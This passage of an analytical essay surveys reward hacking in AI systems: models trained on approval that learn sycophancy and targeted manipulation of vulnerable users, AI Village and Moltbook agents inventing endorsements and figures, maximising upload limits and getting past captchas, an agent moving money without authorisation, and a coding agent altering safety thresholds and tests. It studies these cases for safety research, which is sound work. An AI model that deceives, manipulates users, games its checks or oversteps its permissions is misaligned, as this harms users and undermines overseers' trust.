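They also tested whether real people shared the simulated customers' taste. Thirty-eight participants compared sales pitches for 49 products, one written by the untrained Llama and the other by Llama trained with text feedback. They chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, very close to the 55.9% in the simulation. So the persuasive gain does seem to carry over to people, at least in this task. (The significance test treats the 925 choices as independent, which exaggerates its certainty.)

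This doesn't show that the participants fell for deception. GPT-4o flagged 2.6% of this model's pitches as misrepresentation, so about one in a set of 49 would be flagged. The participants also didn't buy anything, and El and Zou didn't run a similar test for elections or social media.

Similar arithmetic applies to Qwen's social media posts. Training added invented numbers to about 3% of them. Even if those posts had won every contest instead of half, they would account for only about 1.6 of the 7.5 points gained. Most of the gain therefore came from something else, and a developer who deleted the posts with invented numbers might have kept nearly all of it. In these results, the misbehaviour looks more like a by-product of the training than the means of winning that the word "bargain" suggests.

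### What Meta learned from hearts

El and Zou point out that simulated customers can't check a claim against their own experience, whereas real users sometimes can. Real users are also busy and react for reasons that have little to do with an answer's quality.

Users of Meta's AI assistant can press on a reply to leave a heart, and they do so for about one reply in a thousand. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict these hearts. Hearts seemed a good proxy because new users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. The predicted score also correlated at 0.95 with the change in real hearts across ten versions of the chat model, though none of those versions had been optimised for hearts.

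Han and colleagues then did so, while also rewarding helpfulness and safety. In a live comparison with at least a million prompts per version, a small weight on hearts raised their number by 9.7%, and a weight three times as large raised it by 28%, from about 100 to 128 per 100,000 replies. The model became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% with the small weight and 2.8% with the large one. Both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions.

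The cause was a pattern in the training data. People tend to leave a heart when they finish a conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely to get one. In those conversations, a satisfying exchange led to both a goodbye and a heart. The model learned to say goodbye without the satisfying exchange, which is a case of causal Goodhart. When one user typed gibberish, the most heavily optimised version said goodbye over and over.

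The helpfulness score fell by 4% with the small weight and 16% with the large one, and the safety score fell as well, although Han and colleagues write in their introduction that the trained models maintained helpfulness and safety. The small weight looks like the better choice, since it produced about a third of the extra hearts that the large one did, with a quarter of the loss in helpfulness and without the repeated goodbyes.

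Another team at Meta had engagement as its stated aim. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a model that plays characters in chats on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. For each version released after the public launch in July 2024, the team ran a week-long comparison that measured breadth, roughly how regularly people used the characters, and depth, how much the people who engaged at all used them. Seven of the eight versions improved engagement, and the largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. The models also got better at staying in character, with violations of their instructions falling from 26.6% to 5.8%.

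The team took its main reward signal from a reward model trained on paid annotators' choices of the more engaging reply. Signals from users, such as a thumbs-up or another message within ten minutes, were noisier, so the team ended up using them only to help select training examples.

Version 12 was the exception among the eight. On users' conversations, the reward model rated its replies above the previous version's in 70.7% of cases, whereas successful versions had scored between 50% and 65%. On conversations from inside the company, the figure was only 43.7%. With real users, depth then fell by 2.9% and breadth hardly changed. Gao and colleagues measured the same rise and fall at OpenAI, but with a gold model in place of millions of people. The team behind version 12 now treats a score above 65% as a warning and aims for about 60%.

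That rule protects Meta against a reward model that no longer predicts engagement. But a version that people used compulsively would still pass, because the rule doesn't test whether engagement reflects how much users benefit from the conversations.

### Learning which users to mislead

The goodbyes were a nuisance that any user could notice. Training on approval can have worse results when some users approve of answers that harm them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, partly because experimenting on real users would be hard to justify.

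They started from a version of Llama with 8 billion parameters that had already been through safety training. Another language model played the users and rated the replies. In each round, the highest-rated conversations became examples to imitate and the lowest-rated ones examples to avoid. The users came in four kinds:

- Some described a temptation, such as drugs or violence, and wanted encouragement.
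- Some asked for help with a booking. The booking system always failed, but only the chatbot could see the error.
- Some were unsure whether to do something risky, such as skipping their medication. If they did it, they had a good experience and gave higher ratings afterwards.
- Some asked political questions that revealed their own views.

Within a few rounds of training, the model had learned to serve users badly. It encouraged a recovering addict to take heroin before an important evening at work, and it told people that failed bookings had succeeded. It left out the dangers of risky choices so that users would go ahead. On political questions, it agreed with whatever the user seemed to believe, however extreme. This kind of training must have moved the model from harmless answers to these through small steps that each earned a slightly better rating.

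Most people who ask for help with a temptation don't want encouragement to give in, so Williams and colleagues repeated that experiment with only 2% of users rewarding such encouragement. The chatbot also received a note about each user's history and character, and it learned to treat the two groups differently. In one example, a man called Mateo said he had shouted at his assistant in a restaurant kitchen and snapped at his wife. When the note described him as independent, the model praised his courage and offered to look for the causes of his anger. When the note described him as gullible, the model responded to the same message by telling him that his staff were weak and that his wife should be more submissive.

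This follows from the objective, because a model that gives each group what it likes gets higher ratings than one that treats everyone alike. The notes made the groups easy to tell apart. In further tests where half the users were vulnerable, models could also learn to use subtler differences in the first message or clues that emerged during the conversation. In some of these tests, they separated the groups less well.

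Targeting makes the harm hard to find. If 2% of users get bad advice, someone who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none of it. Average ratings won't reveal it either, because the vulnerable users are pleased.

The set-up is artificial in ways that favour manipulation. Real booking systems usually work, and people who stop taking their medication often regret it. Williams and colleagues reply that their result for small minorities makes the realism of the average user less important, because a few people who rate manipulative answers highly are enough. This reply is fair, but the evidence is limited. The experiments show that an ordinary training method can produce a model that finds and exploits such people, but not how many there are or how easy they are to identify in real conversations.

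In theory, manipulation should get worse when a system plans over longer conversations, as with the simulated viewer who learns to like quarrels. Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten turns and found no significant increase in harm compared with one or two turns. They attribute this to unstable training and expect the result to change with better methods.

### Which safeguards helped?

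Williams and colleagues found that mixing standard safety examples into a model's training on ratings barely reduced its harmful behaviour, even when those examples made up 75% of the data. They did improve the model's scores on public tests of flattery and toxicity, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the safety examples had worked.

Filtering the training conversations worked better. Williams and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to check each conversation before training and reject those in which the chatbot had behaved harmfully. They tried several versions, including one that rated harm on a five-point scale and one that used the rejected conversations as examples to avoid. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was best in every case, and combining the better ones didn't add their benefits together.

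The filter failed in two ways. With the tempted users and the political questions, it caught most of the blatant cases, but the model still learned to behave harmfully from borderline ones that got through. With the bookings, the filter stopped the model from lying about success, but the model then learned to talk users out of booking. It told someone who wanted a weekend pass to a film festival that reading subtitles could be tiring and that a trailer might be a better start. This harm was harder for the filter to detect, and it would be harder for the user to notice too, because there would be no missing ticket to discover.

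The public tests mostly failed to distinguish the manipulative models from the original model, even when every simulated user in training had been vulnerable. When only 2% of the users had been vulnerable, the scores were the same as before training. General tests don't contain the cues that trigger the manipulation. A language model that read the chatbot's answers to the *training* prompts could spot blatant manipulation but often missed subtle manipulation, and only the developer has those prompts.

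### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had several safeguards in place when it updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, in April 2025. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the new version tried to please people by flattering them, and also by validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions.

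The update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial when tested separately. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also thinks users' ratings probably made the problem worse, because they can favour agreeable answers. In some cases, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations contributed too. OpenAI calls this an early assessment, and its account includes no experiment that separates the effect of the thumbs-up reward from the effects of the other changes.

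Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual tests of ability, safety and behaviour. The results generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, mostly because of its tone. OpenAI released it despite their doubts because the figures were favourable.

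The trial with users was a weaker check than it seemed because it relied on ratings, preferences between pairs of answers and patterns of use. A model that has learned to get thumbs-up will do well in a trial based on such ratings, whether or not its answers have improved. The testers' impressions were the only evidence in the process from outside the proxy that pointed to a problem.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI judged that the prompt change had reduced much of the harm, but it still replaced the model, as one would expect when the fault lies in the weights.

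OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from earlier that week, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. In the longer account, OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to let behaviour problems block a release even when the metrics look good. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, welcomed the explanation but considered it risky to include thumbs-up data at all. Meta's results with the smaller weight on hearts suggest that a small weight can be tolerable, although the rate of goodbyes still nearly tripled.

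Sycophancy can be measured directly, but an overall rate can hide large differences between topics. In a passage that the software developer Simon Willison quoted in May 2026, Anthropic reports using an automatic classifier on conversations in which people asked its Claude models for personal guidance. The classifier found sycophancy in 9% of them overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. These figures don't measure how much of the sycophancy comes from training on people's approval, but they suggest where to look for it, since hearts in Meta's experiment also increased most when people wanted role-play, companionship or support with relationships.

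## What do AI agents do when they are simply told to grow an audience?

An audience can change how an AI agent writes without any training. If the agent checks its statistics before posting, the reactions to its last post become part of its input. Pan, Jones and colleagues studied this in *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (2024). They define *in-context reward hacking* as a model optimising an objective while in use, with its weights unchanged, and causing harmful side effects.

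### A loop with no training in it

In their best-known experiment, an agent tried to make tweets more engaging. Each round, it wrote a tweet, which another language model compared with an alternative in place of human readers. The agent then revised the more engaging version in the next round. Engagement rose over the rounds, but so did toxicity as scored by an automatic classifier, even though the agent had not been asked to write ruder tweets.

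Such a loop can change a post much more than best-of-*n* selection can, because each round starts from the last winner. Suppose each new draft is on average as heated as the post it revises, with a spread of one standard deviation, and the agent always keeps the more heated of two drafts. Each round then adds about 0.56 standard deviations, so after ten rounds and 20 drafts the post is 5.6 standard deviations more heated than the original. Picking the most heated of 20 drafts written from scratch would add only 1.9, and it would take tens of millions of such drafts to reach 5.6. A real model probably slips back towards its usual style between rounds, so it would drift less.

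The drift is easier to undo than a trained habit. If the owner of the educational channel clears her agent's history and any notes it keeps for itself, its next script comes from the base policy again. Any notes she leaves would carry the drift into the next session.

Pan and colleagues also describe a loop in which the agent responds to an error message by changing its plan instead of its wording. In one test, an agent that was supposed to pay a bill found too little money in the account, so it moved some from elsewhere without authorisation. A test that scores single answers will miss both kinds of loop, because the first answer may be harmless.

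The experiment used models that are now several generations old, such as GPT-4, and programs played both the readers and the judge. El and Zou's experiments and the earlier case of a prompt refined by trial and selection support parts of the result, but neither put a recent agent in charge of a live account. The evidence about such agents comes mainly from people who deployed them and described what happened.

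### Three hundred emails

AI Digest runs the AI Village, where a changing group of agents, each with its own computer, share a chat room and pursue open-ended goals on the live internet. On 20 October 2025, AI Digest told the agents to reduce global poverty as much as they could, and on 3 November it told them to create "a popular daily puzzle game like Wordle".

Over two weeks, four Claude models working on these goals tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists. Tekofsky, who helps run the Village and had access to the agents' reasoning and memory, reports in *What Do We Tell the Humans?* that most of the emails contained false statements. The agents had also invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anybody.

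For the poverty goal, Claude Opus 4.1 had built a tool that checks which benefits a person can claim. One charity, Heifer International, replied to the emails about it and rejected the tool twice. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that a polite refusal showed that the charity had reviewed the tool. It told the other agents that Heifer had "validated" the tool and that this counted as "social proof". Successive emails then claimed that Heifer found the tool valuable, that its senior director had tested it, and that the charity had adopted it fully. Eventually Opus 4.1 wrote that Heifer was "deploying globally", although it had received one of the rejections itself and its memory contained both that rejection and the claim of social proof.

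The agents also made false claims in their emails about the puzzle game, though no misread reply prompted these. Most were accurate for the first five to ten emails and then began to make things up. Claude Haiku 4.5 reported that "major healthcare organizations nationwide" had deployed the game. Claude Sonnet 3.7 invented usage figures and testimonials from teachers who didn't exist. The only reasoning it gave beside the figures was "User growth/traction metrics to demonstrate relevance".

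That note is the best evidence here that an agent chose a falsehood for its effect, because it describes what the figures were for and the model had no real ones to report. But it doesn't show that the model was keeping track of which numbers were real. Tekofsky ran each of 16 models for dozens to hundreds of hours and found no case in which an agent stated an intention to lie and then lied.

The in-context loop only partly explains this. Few emails arrived and hardly anyone answered, so the agents had almost no reactions to learn from, and the exaggerations can't have spread because they worked better. A simpler explanation is that agents took their own and each other's earlier claims as facts and added to them. Their output still fed back into their input, as in the tweet experiment, but there was no audience to select among the versions.

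The invented addresses are also evidence against the idea that the agents were skilfully pursuing popularity. Emailing a made-up address doesn't grow an audience, so the agents' inventions sometimes served their purpose and sometimes defeated it.

Not every model behaved like this. Gemini 2.5 Pro sent seven emails, all truthful, while GPT-5, which also sent seven, made up endorsements. Gemini's record is encouraging but short. Most of the Claude models were still accurate at about that point in the puzzle-game campaign, so a longer record might have looked different.

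Accounts of these episodes can differ even on basic facts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the summary of the poverty goal on AI Digest's timeline and reported that no charities replied. AI Digest warns that these summaries may contain inaccuracies. Tekofsky's account is better because she quotes the agents' reactions to replies from the charity Heifer. After these campaigns, the operators told the agents to stop sending unsolicited email.

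### More of everything

On 17 November 2025 the operators told each agent to start a blog, write about whatever it liked and "establish an audience", according to AI Digest's *Start a Substack and join the blogosphere* (2025). This instruction was much closer to the channel owner's. The kickoff message suggested responding to other bloggers.

Haiku 4.5 led a campaign to leave comments on blogs about data analysis. The comments all told the same story, about a dashboard that had shown one visitor when there had been 121. The agents counted each placement as a "node" and reported 50 of them with a 100% success rate, although many sites had blocked them with logins and paywalls. The operators had asked for something like this, since replying to other bloggers is how people join a scene, but posting 50 copies of an anecdote is closer to advertising. The agents had also made up a new proxy, the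 number of nodes, which measures readership even less directly than a subscriber count does.

Then several agents stopped working on their blogs to help a colleague repair a faulty automation script, which took nine days. An agent focused only on gaining readers would probably not have done that. The agents neglected the goal in the same two weeks in which they had pursued it too far.

An earlier contest had rewarded volume more directly. In June 2025, AI Digest asked each agent to open a merchandise shop and said the one with the most profit would win. Claude Opus 4 won with $126. According to the timeline's model-written summary, it won by posting a large number of promotional articles on a free publishing site.

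The agents' behavior during the Village's YouTube week is harder to excuse as a natural reading of the instructions. On 18 May 2026 the operators asked each agent to run a channel for human viewers. They wanted quality instead of quantity and suggested "1-10 videos per channel". They said that either end of the range was fine and that the goal was not about promotion. AI Digest's *Run your own Youtube channel!* (2026) reports that several agents had published ten videos by the end of the first day. Claude Opus 4.5 made ten musings, some under a minute and a half long, and one announcement of a tenth video read "MAXIMUM GOAL ACHIEVED".

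Several agents treated the upper end of the permitted range as a target, although nobody had told them to maximise anything. It was the only thing in the request that they could count. The quality of a video is harder to judge than the number of uploads, particularly for agents that can't easily watch or listen to one. The limit stopped most of the agents at ten uploads, but it also seems to have encouraged them to make that many, whereas the channel owner might expect a limit to protect her from an open-ended objective.

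The next day, Tekofsky objected that most of the agents had uploaded many low-quality videos, and she capped uploads at one a day. The agents then began reviewing each other's work scene by scene, and one wrote that it had prioritized reaching the maximum over making anything excellent. GPT-5.5 published nothing all week because it could not finish checking its audio.

According to the summary of that week, the agents had "genuinely internalized" the feedback, but its figures make this doubtful. A model that joined on the third day published ten videos in two days, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had made "forty-some" by the fifth day. If those numbers are right and the videos were published, both models broke the daily cap, and Sonnet 4.6 also broke the original limit of ten. The same model wrote the summary, which describes the forty-some videos as having real academic depth but leaves open whether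 they were what the operators had wanted.

### From one hour to three days

The clearest case of an agent told to gain followers is also the most anecdotal. In February 2026 the operator of an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 reported that the agent was making things up "all the time" on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that had opened in late January. Agents post, comment and vote there much as people do on Reddit, and Fortune (2026) describes them as mimicking the online forums in their training data.

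In its first post, the agent claimed to have spent months working on scheduling and routing problems. Another copy of the model had worked on them for about a day, and the agent had read the result. In its second post, the agent said its operator had asked it to reorganise 14 interdependent code files, but the operator had never done so. Later the agent wrote a program that ran in the background, voting for other agents' posts and replying to them. Moltbook required users to solve a garbled arithmetic problem before each post or comment, so the agent wrote a solver that succeeded about three-quarters of the time. The agent opened a post about the program by saying it had been running for three days, when it had been running for about an hour.

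The agent had chosen its own growth tactics. According to its notes, these were to look for posts with between 3 and 50 votes, reply to every comment it received, and follow everyone whose posts it commented on. By the time the operator questioned it about the false posts, it had written 39 posts and 1,450 comments.

The operator and the agent describe the instruction differently, and the operator's own descriptions vary. The operator first said the agent had no instructions except to get followers. When asked for the exact prompt, the operator said there wasn't really one. The agent had first been free to post about whatever it felt like, and "at some point" the operator told it to maximise its followers, but only if it felt comfortable doing so. The agent summed up its instructions as "do what you want" and denied that anyone had told it to maximise its votes or do whatever it took.

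If the false story about the 14 files came before the instruction about followers, the instruction didn't cause it. Even if the instruction came first, the audience's reactions can't explain falsehoods in an agent's first two posts, because there had been little or nothing to react to. These falsehoods look more like imitation. People who write about their work on forums often open with a incident from the past week, and an agent that has no such experience has to leave the incident out or make one up.

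The figure of three days is more plausibly a result of optimisation, since the agent had by then posted for a while and kept notes on what worked. But the operator pointed out that language models are bad at keeping track of time, so it could have been a mistake. When asked, the agent said it was not a mistake and that it had picked the number for effect. It blamed the platform, where specific details attract engagement and nobody checks them.

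The agent's word is poor evidence for that theory, though the theory sounds right. Earlier in the same conversation, the agent had said that it invented things only before it had real experiences to describe, and that it didn't think its later posts contained any inventions. When the operator then brought up the three days, it gave a new explanation. A model asked why it wrote something composes a plausible answer from the text available to it, which is also how the agent composed the story about the 14 files.

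Nobody has reported how many followers the agent gained, or whether its invented posts did better than its accurate ones. Security researchers at Wiz found that the 1.5 million agents Moltbook claimed belonged to about 17,000 human accounts, so a follower there might be one of dozens run by the same person. The operator also didn't think the agent was doing everything it could to succeed. It sometimes announced a break from engagement and spent the time reading.

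### Four radio stations

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run real businesses, gave each of four models an internet radio station, $20 and a single prompt. Shimabukuro (2026) quotes the core of the prompt as "Develop your own radio personality and turn a profit." The agents could buy songs, plan programmes, look for sponsors, answer listeners and read their audience figures. They had an open-ended goal and listeners to attract, so they had the opportunity to try the tactics seen on Moltbook.

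Mostly they didn't. The Decoder's *Four AI models ran radio stations for six months* describes stations that drifted into habits no audience would have wanted:

- Claude Haiku 4.5 became a political activist after a shooting by immigration officers in Minneapolis. It spent the rest of its money on protest songs, grew critical of its working conditions and tried to quit.
- Gemini 3.1 Pro began well, but within days it was pairing historical disasters with jokily chosen pop songs. Later it used the phrase "Stay in the manifest" up to 229 times a day, in 99% of its broadcasts for 84 days.
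- Grok read its internal notation on air and gave one weather report every three minutes, also for 84 days. It announced sponsors that it didn't have.
- GPT spoke in careful prose, mentioned the producers of its records and caused no trouble.

In those months, the only real sponsorship was a $45 deal that Gemini closed. Andon Labs attributes the poor results partly to the simple software the agents acted through, which it later replaced.

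The stations' worst broadcasts lowered the proxy along with the true goal, so they weren't reward hacking, even though the stations had a measurable goal and behaved badly. Repeating one weather report for 84 days didn't earn money or hold listeners. Haiku lost its budget and nearly lost its station because of its activism. Of the failures listed, only Grok's imaginary sponsors resemble the Village emails, and they brought in nothing either.

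The agents also had few listeners to learn from at first. The stations had broadcast to almost nobody before Andon Labs publicised them in May 2026, according to Shimabukuro, whose article (written with ChatGPT's help) summarises the company's July update. Thousands of listeners then arrived, and by July the four stations had earned about $5,700 between them. Claude's station had the largest share of listening time, at 41%, and had developed a warmer style that acknowledged individual listeners. The style could be a response to the audience, but Andon Labs had also moved the station from Haiku to the stronger Opus 4.7 in April, so the new model may account for the change.

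The agents could write software, buy advertising and send email, but even when they had listeners they didn't focus single-mindedly on promotion, and they spent most of their income on more songs. Some listeners exploited the agents more successfully than the agents exploited anyone. One person paid Grok's station a dollar, and Grok mentioned this "sponsor" 131 times. Others persuaded Gemini to play a Nazi marching song, and Gemini apologised for it.

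### Telling optimisation from ordinary error

None of these field cases had a control group. The operators did not observe the same agents in the same week without a goal, so nobody knows how many of the falsehoods the goal caused.

The missing comparison with agents not told to grow an audience could matter a great deal. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) examined Chirper.ai, a platform like X on which every user is a language model with a memory and an invented personality. It found that 31% of the agents had shared at least one toxic post. Their prompts gave them a character to play, and the study describes no instruction to gain followers. The 31% figure also depends on how much the agents post. If one post in a hundred is toxic, an agent that posts 37 times has a 31% chance of producing at least one. An agent that posts more to grow its audience will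 therefore produce more toxic posts even if the same share of its posts is toxic.

An agent might invent a testimonial for at least three reasons. It may have expected the testimonial to win people over, or written it because earlier ones had. It may have been imitating promotional emails, which usually contain testimonials. Or it may have lost track of what was true, as language models do when they write about history or law. The channel owner would want to know which explanation applies, because the remedies differ. Changing the measure should help with the first, rewording the task with the second, and giving the agent better records with the third.

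Experiments could tell them apart by changing one thing at a time:

| Change | Pursuit of followers | Imitation of promotional writing | Ordinary error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for posts without mentioning followers or promotion | Fewer falsehoods | Fewer falsehoods | Little change |
| Show the agent its audience figures in shuffled order | Falsehoods no longer grow with feedback | Little change | Little change |
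| Make false claims cost followers, and tell the agent so | Fewer falsehoods | Little change | Perhaps slightly fewer, through extra care |

The shuffled figures would isolate the feedback loop that Pan and colleagues described. The agent would still receive numbers, but they would be unrelated to its posts, so it could not learn which posts had worked. If its falsehoods increased just as fast, audience feedback would not be the cause. The last row tests for planning, because an agent that invents things to gain followers should stop if doing so makes it lose followers.

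Researchers would also need to count the errors that don't help the agent. An agent that only confuses facts should understate its success about as often as it overstates it. In the Village emails, the false claims about the products overwhelmingly flattered them, which is hard to explain as random error. But imitation of promotional emails, which also flatter their products, would explain this pattern as well as pursuit of the goal would. The invented addresses still suggest that at least some of the agents' inventions were ordinary error.

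The sample needed is not large by laboratory standards. Suppose that 5% of an agent's ordinary posts contain an invented detail and that an instruction to gain followers doubles this to 10%. A comparison would need about 435 independent posts under each instruction to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Independence is the harder requirement, because once an agent has written a false claim into its memory, it keeps turning up in later posts. The posts would therefore have to come from many separate runs. The Village's 300 emails were not independent, because they came from four agents that shared a chat room, and in the poverty campaign a misreading of one rejection had spread to all four.

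## Can the unwanted paths be forbidden?

The owner of the educational channel could forbid her agent to buy followers or invent stories. A ban may well stop the behaviour it describes, but the agent still has the same goal and will look for another way to reach it.

### One rule at a time

Suppose the agent again has £1,000 and an instruction to gain as many followers as possible. As before, a follower costs 2p through a dealer in fake accounts, £1 through misleading titles and £5 through better lessons. The agent now has three more options. An agency charges 4p per follower and quietly gets them from the same dealer, an invented story about the teacher's illness attracts followers for 50p each, and a public quarrel with another teacher attracts them for £2 each. The agent follows every rule exactly as written, then takes the cheapest path left.

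| Rule the owner adds | Cheapest path still allowed | Followers for £1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Fake accounts from the dealer | 50,000 |
| Don't buy accounts | Followers from the agency | 25,000 |
| Don't pay anyone for followers | The invented illness | 2,000 |
| Don't make false statements | Titles that are true but misleading | 1,000 |
| Don't mislead anyone | The quarrel | 500 |
| Don't attack other teachers | Better lessons | 200 |

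Five rules get the owner what she wanted, but only because the example has six paths. A real agent could think of many more, and she would often learn about one only after the agent had taken it. The rules also get harder to apply. It is easy to tell whether someone paid for an account, but people can disagree about whether a true statement misleads. And an owner who judges the agent by its follower count will see its performance drop with every rule she adds.

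Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, calls this pattern the nearest unblocked strategy. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, gives the general form. If a system rates X as the best option, and the designer adds a penalty P meant to exclude everything like X, the next-best option may be X′, the option most similar to X that P misses.

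X′ tends to be close to X because a small change often keeps most of what made X score well. After the ban on buying accounts, the agent went to the same dealer through an agency. The broader ban on paying for followers cut the total by 92%, so a rule that covers a whole family of paths can be well worth writing. Numerical limits have a similar weakness, since the highest score is often at the limit. When the operators of the AI Village suggested one to ten videos per channel, several agents made ten.

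The example also assumes that the agent obeys its instructions, which it may not. El and Zou told their models to stay faithful to the source, yet most kinds of misbehaviour became more common after they trained the models on an audience's choices.

### Wishes and the things they leave out

*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (Yudkowsky, 2007) gives an extreme example of the problem, an imaginary machine called the Outcome Pump, which has no mind and resets time until a specified outcome occurs. Its user wants to get his mother out of a burning building. The machine doesn't understand English, so he shows it a photograph of her and asks for more distance between her and the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body away from the building.

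The pump tends to produce the future that was already most likely among those that meet the condition. If a firefighter had one chance in 1,000 of carrying the mother out, and an explosion had one chance in 100 of throwing her out, the pump would produce the explosion about ten times as often as the rescue. The user could add that she must be alive, but she might then survive with terrible injuries. He wants many things from a rescue that he would never think to mention.

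More detail doesn't obviously solve this. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* opens with a wish for good health that specifies the rate of healing in standard deviations and the number of days a year an illness may last. Yudkowsky concludes that no wish is safe unless it contains the whole of human morality. He makes exceptions for genies too weak or too stupid to do much damage, and for a genie that already wants to do what its owner should have wished for.

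### Why people can work under vague contracts

Lawyers and economists have long dealt with the same problem in agreements between people. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The contract looks complete, but it doesn't cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

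Contracts have such gaps for several reasons. The parties can't foresee everything, and working out terms for unlikely events costs more than it is worth. Some conditions are useless in a contract because no court could check them. The parties may also leave a gap on purpose, expecting to renegotiate when they know more or to let a court decide. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find a counterpart to each of these reasons in AI. For example, the channel owner can't reward real understanding if there is no known way to teach a system to recognise it. They conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

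People nevertheless hire each other under incomplete contracts all the time. If a robot's reward depends only on moving boxes across a room, it will knock over a vase in its path. A person paid only to move boxes will walk around the vase, because law and custom add implied terms to the contract and the worker knows roughly what they are.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore expect any robust solution to need AI that can consult norms from outside its reward. They don't think a designer could write the norms down in advance, because the right answer varies too much. If the boxes contain medical equipment for trauma patients, the vase doesn't matter, unless perhaps it is sacred to those patients.

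The human worker knows the norms and has a reason to follow them, since breaking the vase could mean paying for it, getting a bad reputation or feeling guilty. An AI agent might know the norms but have no reason to follow them. Economists sometimes handle this by giving the worker a stake in the whole business. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest similarly basing the reward of a system that tags photographs on a social network on the network's size, advertising revenue and any bad publicity. The channel owner could likewise make the agent's reward depend on complaints and the number of followers who leave within a year. This would make some bad paths less attractive, but the reward would still be a proxy, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about omitted attributes would still apply to it.

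### How much information does a safe objective need?

Both arguments imply that a safe objective would have to be very detailed. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Henrik Marklund, Alex Infanger and Benjamin Van Roy try to calculate how detailed. They study objectives that score only outcomes, such as a follower count, and call them *consequentialist*. A *deontological* objective scores the actions themselves, as when a developer trains a model to imitate what people do.

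One example from Marklund and colleagues is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid and is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. Marklund and colleagues concede that a designer can usually rule out any particular failure once someone has identified it, but they worry that there are too many possible failures to list beforehand.

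The theorem uses two reference points on a scale of true reward from −1 to 1. The higher one is the best reward a policy can get with no information about its environment or the designer's wishes. An example might be a robot with an untrained neural network, which falls over and lies there. The lower one is the reward when an agent that knows its environment perfectly pursues a goal unrelated to the designer's. Marklund and colleagues expect this to be much worse, because the agent would competently rearrange the world for no good purpose. They set a safety threshold *t* between these points and call any reward below it a catastrophe.

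Let *b* be the baseline, defined as the average true reward from pursuing the unrelated goal plus half its standard deviation. Let *a* be the *attainability*, the chance that a capable agent aiming for a particular outcome could bring it about, averaged over the environments it might find itself in. (If outcomes differ in this, *a* is the highest value.) To reach the threshold, the proxy must carry at least

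(1/*a*) · [ *t* · log₂(*t*/*b*) + (1 − *t*) · log₂((1 − *t*)/(1 − *b*)) ]

bits of information about the true reward. The expression in square brackets is the KL divergence between two biased coins, one with probability *t* of heads and the other with probability *b*. It measures roughly how much the designer must convey to pick out one good outcome.

The factor 1/*a* arises because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be possible. Suppose she writes a ranked list of acceptable outcomes, each with one chance in a million of being possible. On average, the agent would go through about a million entries to find one it could achieve. If the list ended before it found one, the agent would choose among outcomes she had never considered.

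Marklund and colleagues give a short proof for a simplified case. They sort all outcomes at random into 1/*a* groups, only one of which will be possible. The designer must write the reward before she knows which group that is, so the reward has to rank a safe outcome highest in most groups. She can't use information about one group to learn about the others, so the total number of bits needed is the sum of the bits needed for each group.

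### A threshold, a baseline and a third of a megabyte

With a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline of 0.01, the expression in square brackets equals 2.33 bits. If attainability is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.33 million bits, or about 0.3 megabytes. A person's choice between two outcomes conveys at most one bit, so the designer would have to collect at least 2.33 million choices. That is about eight times as many as in the largest reward-model experiment described earlier, but a large company could collect that many.

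The table shows how the minimum changes with the baseline and the attainability, keeping the threshold at 0.5.

| Baseline | Attainability of one in a thousand | One in a million | One in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.3 kilobytes | 0.3 megabytes | 0.3 gigabytes |
| One in a million | 1.1 kilobytes | 1.1 megabytes | 1.1 gigabytes |
| One in a trillion | 2.4 kilobytes | 2.4 megabytes | 2.4 gigabytes |

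All of these amounts are feasible, so the claim that a safe objective needs a prohibitive amount of information depends on far more extreme values. For the coding agent, Marklund and colleagues treat an outcome as a record of everything the agent will observe. They suggest that specifying one might take terabytes, and that a good plan might need millions or billions of them.

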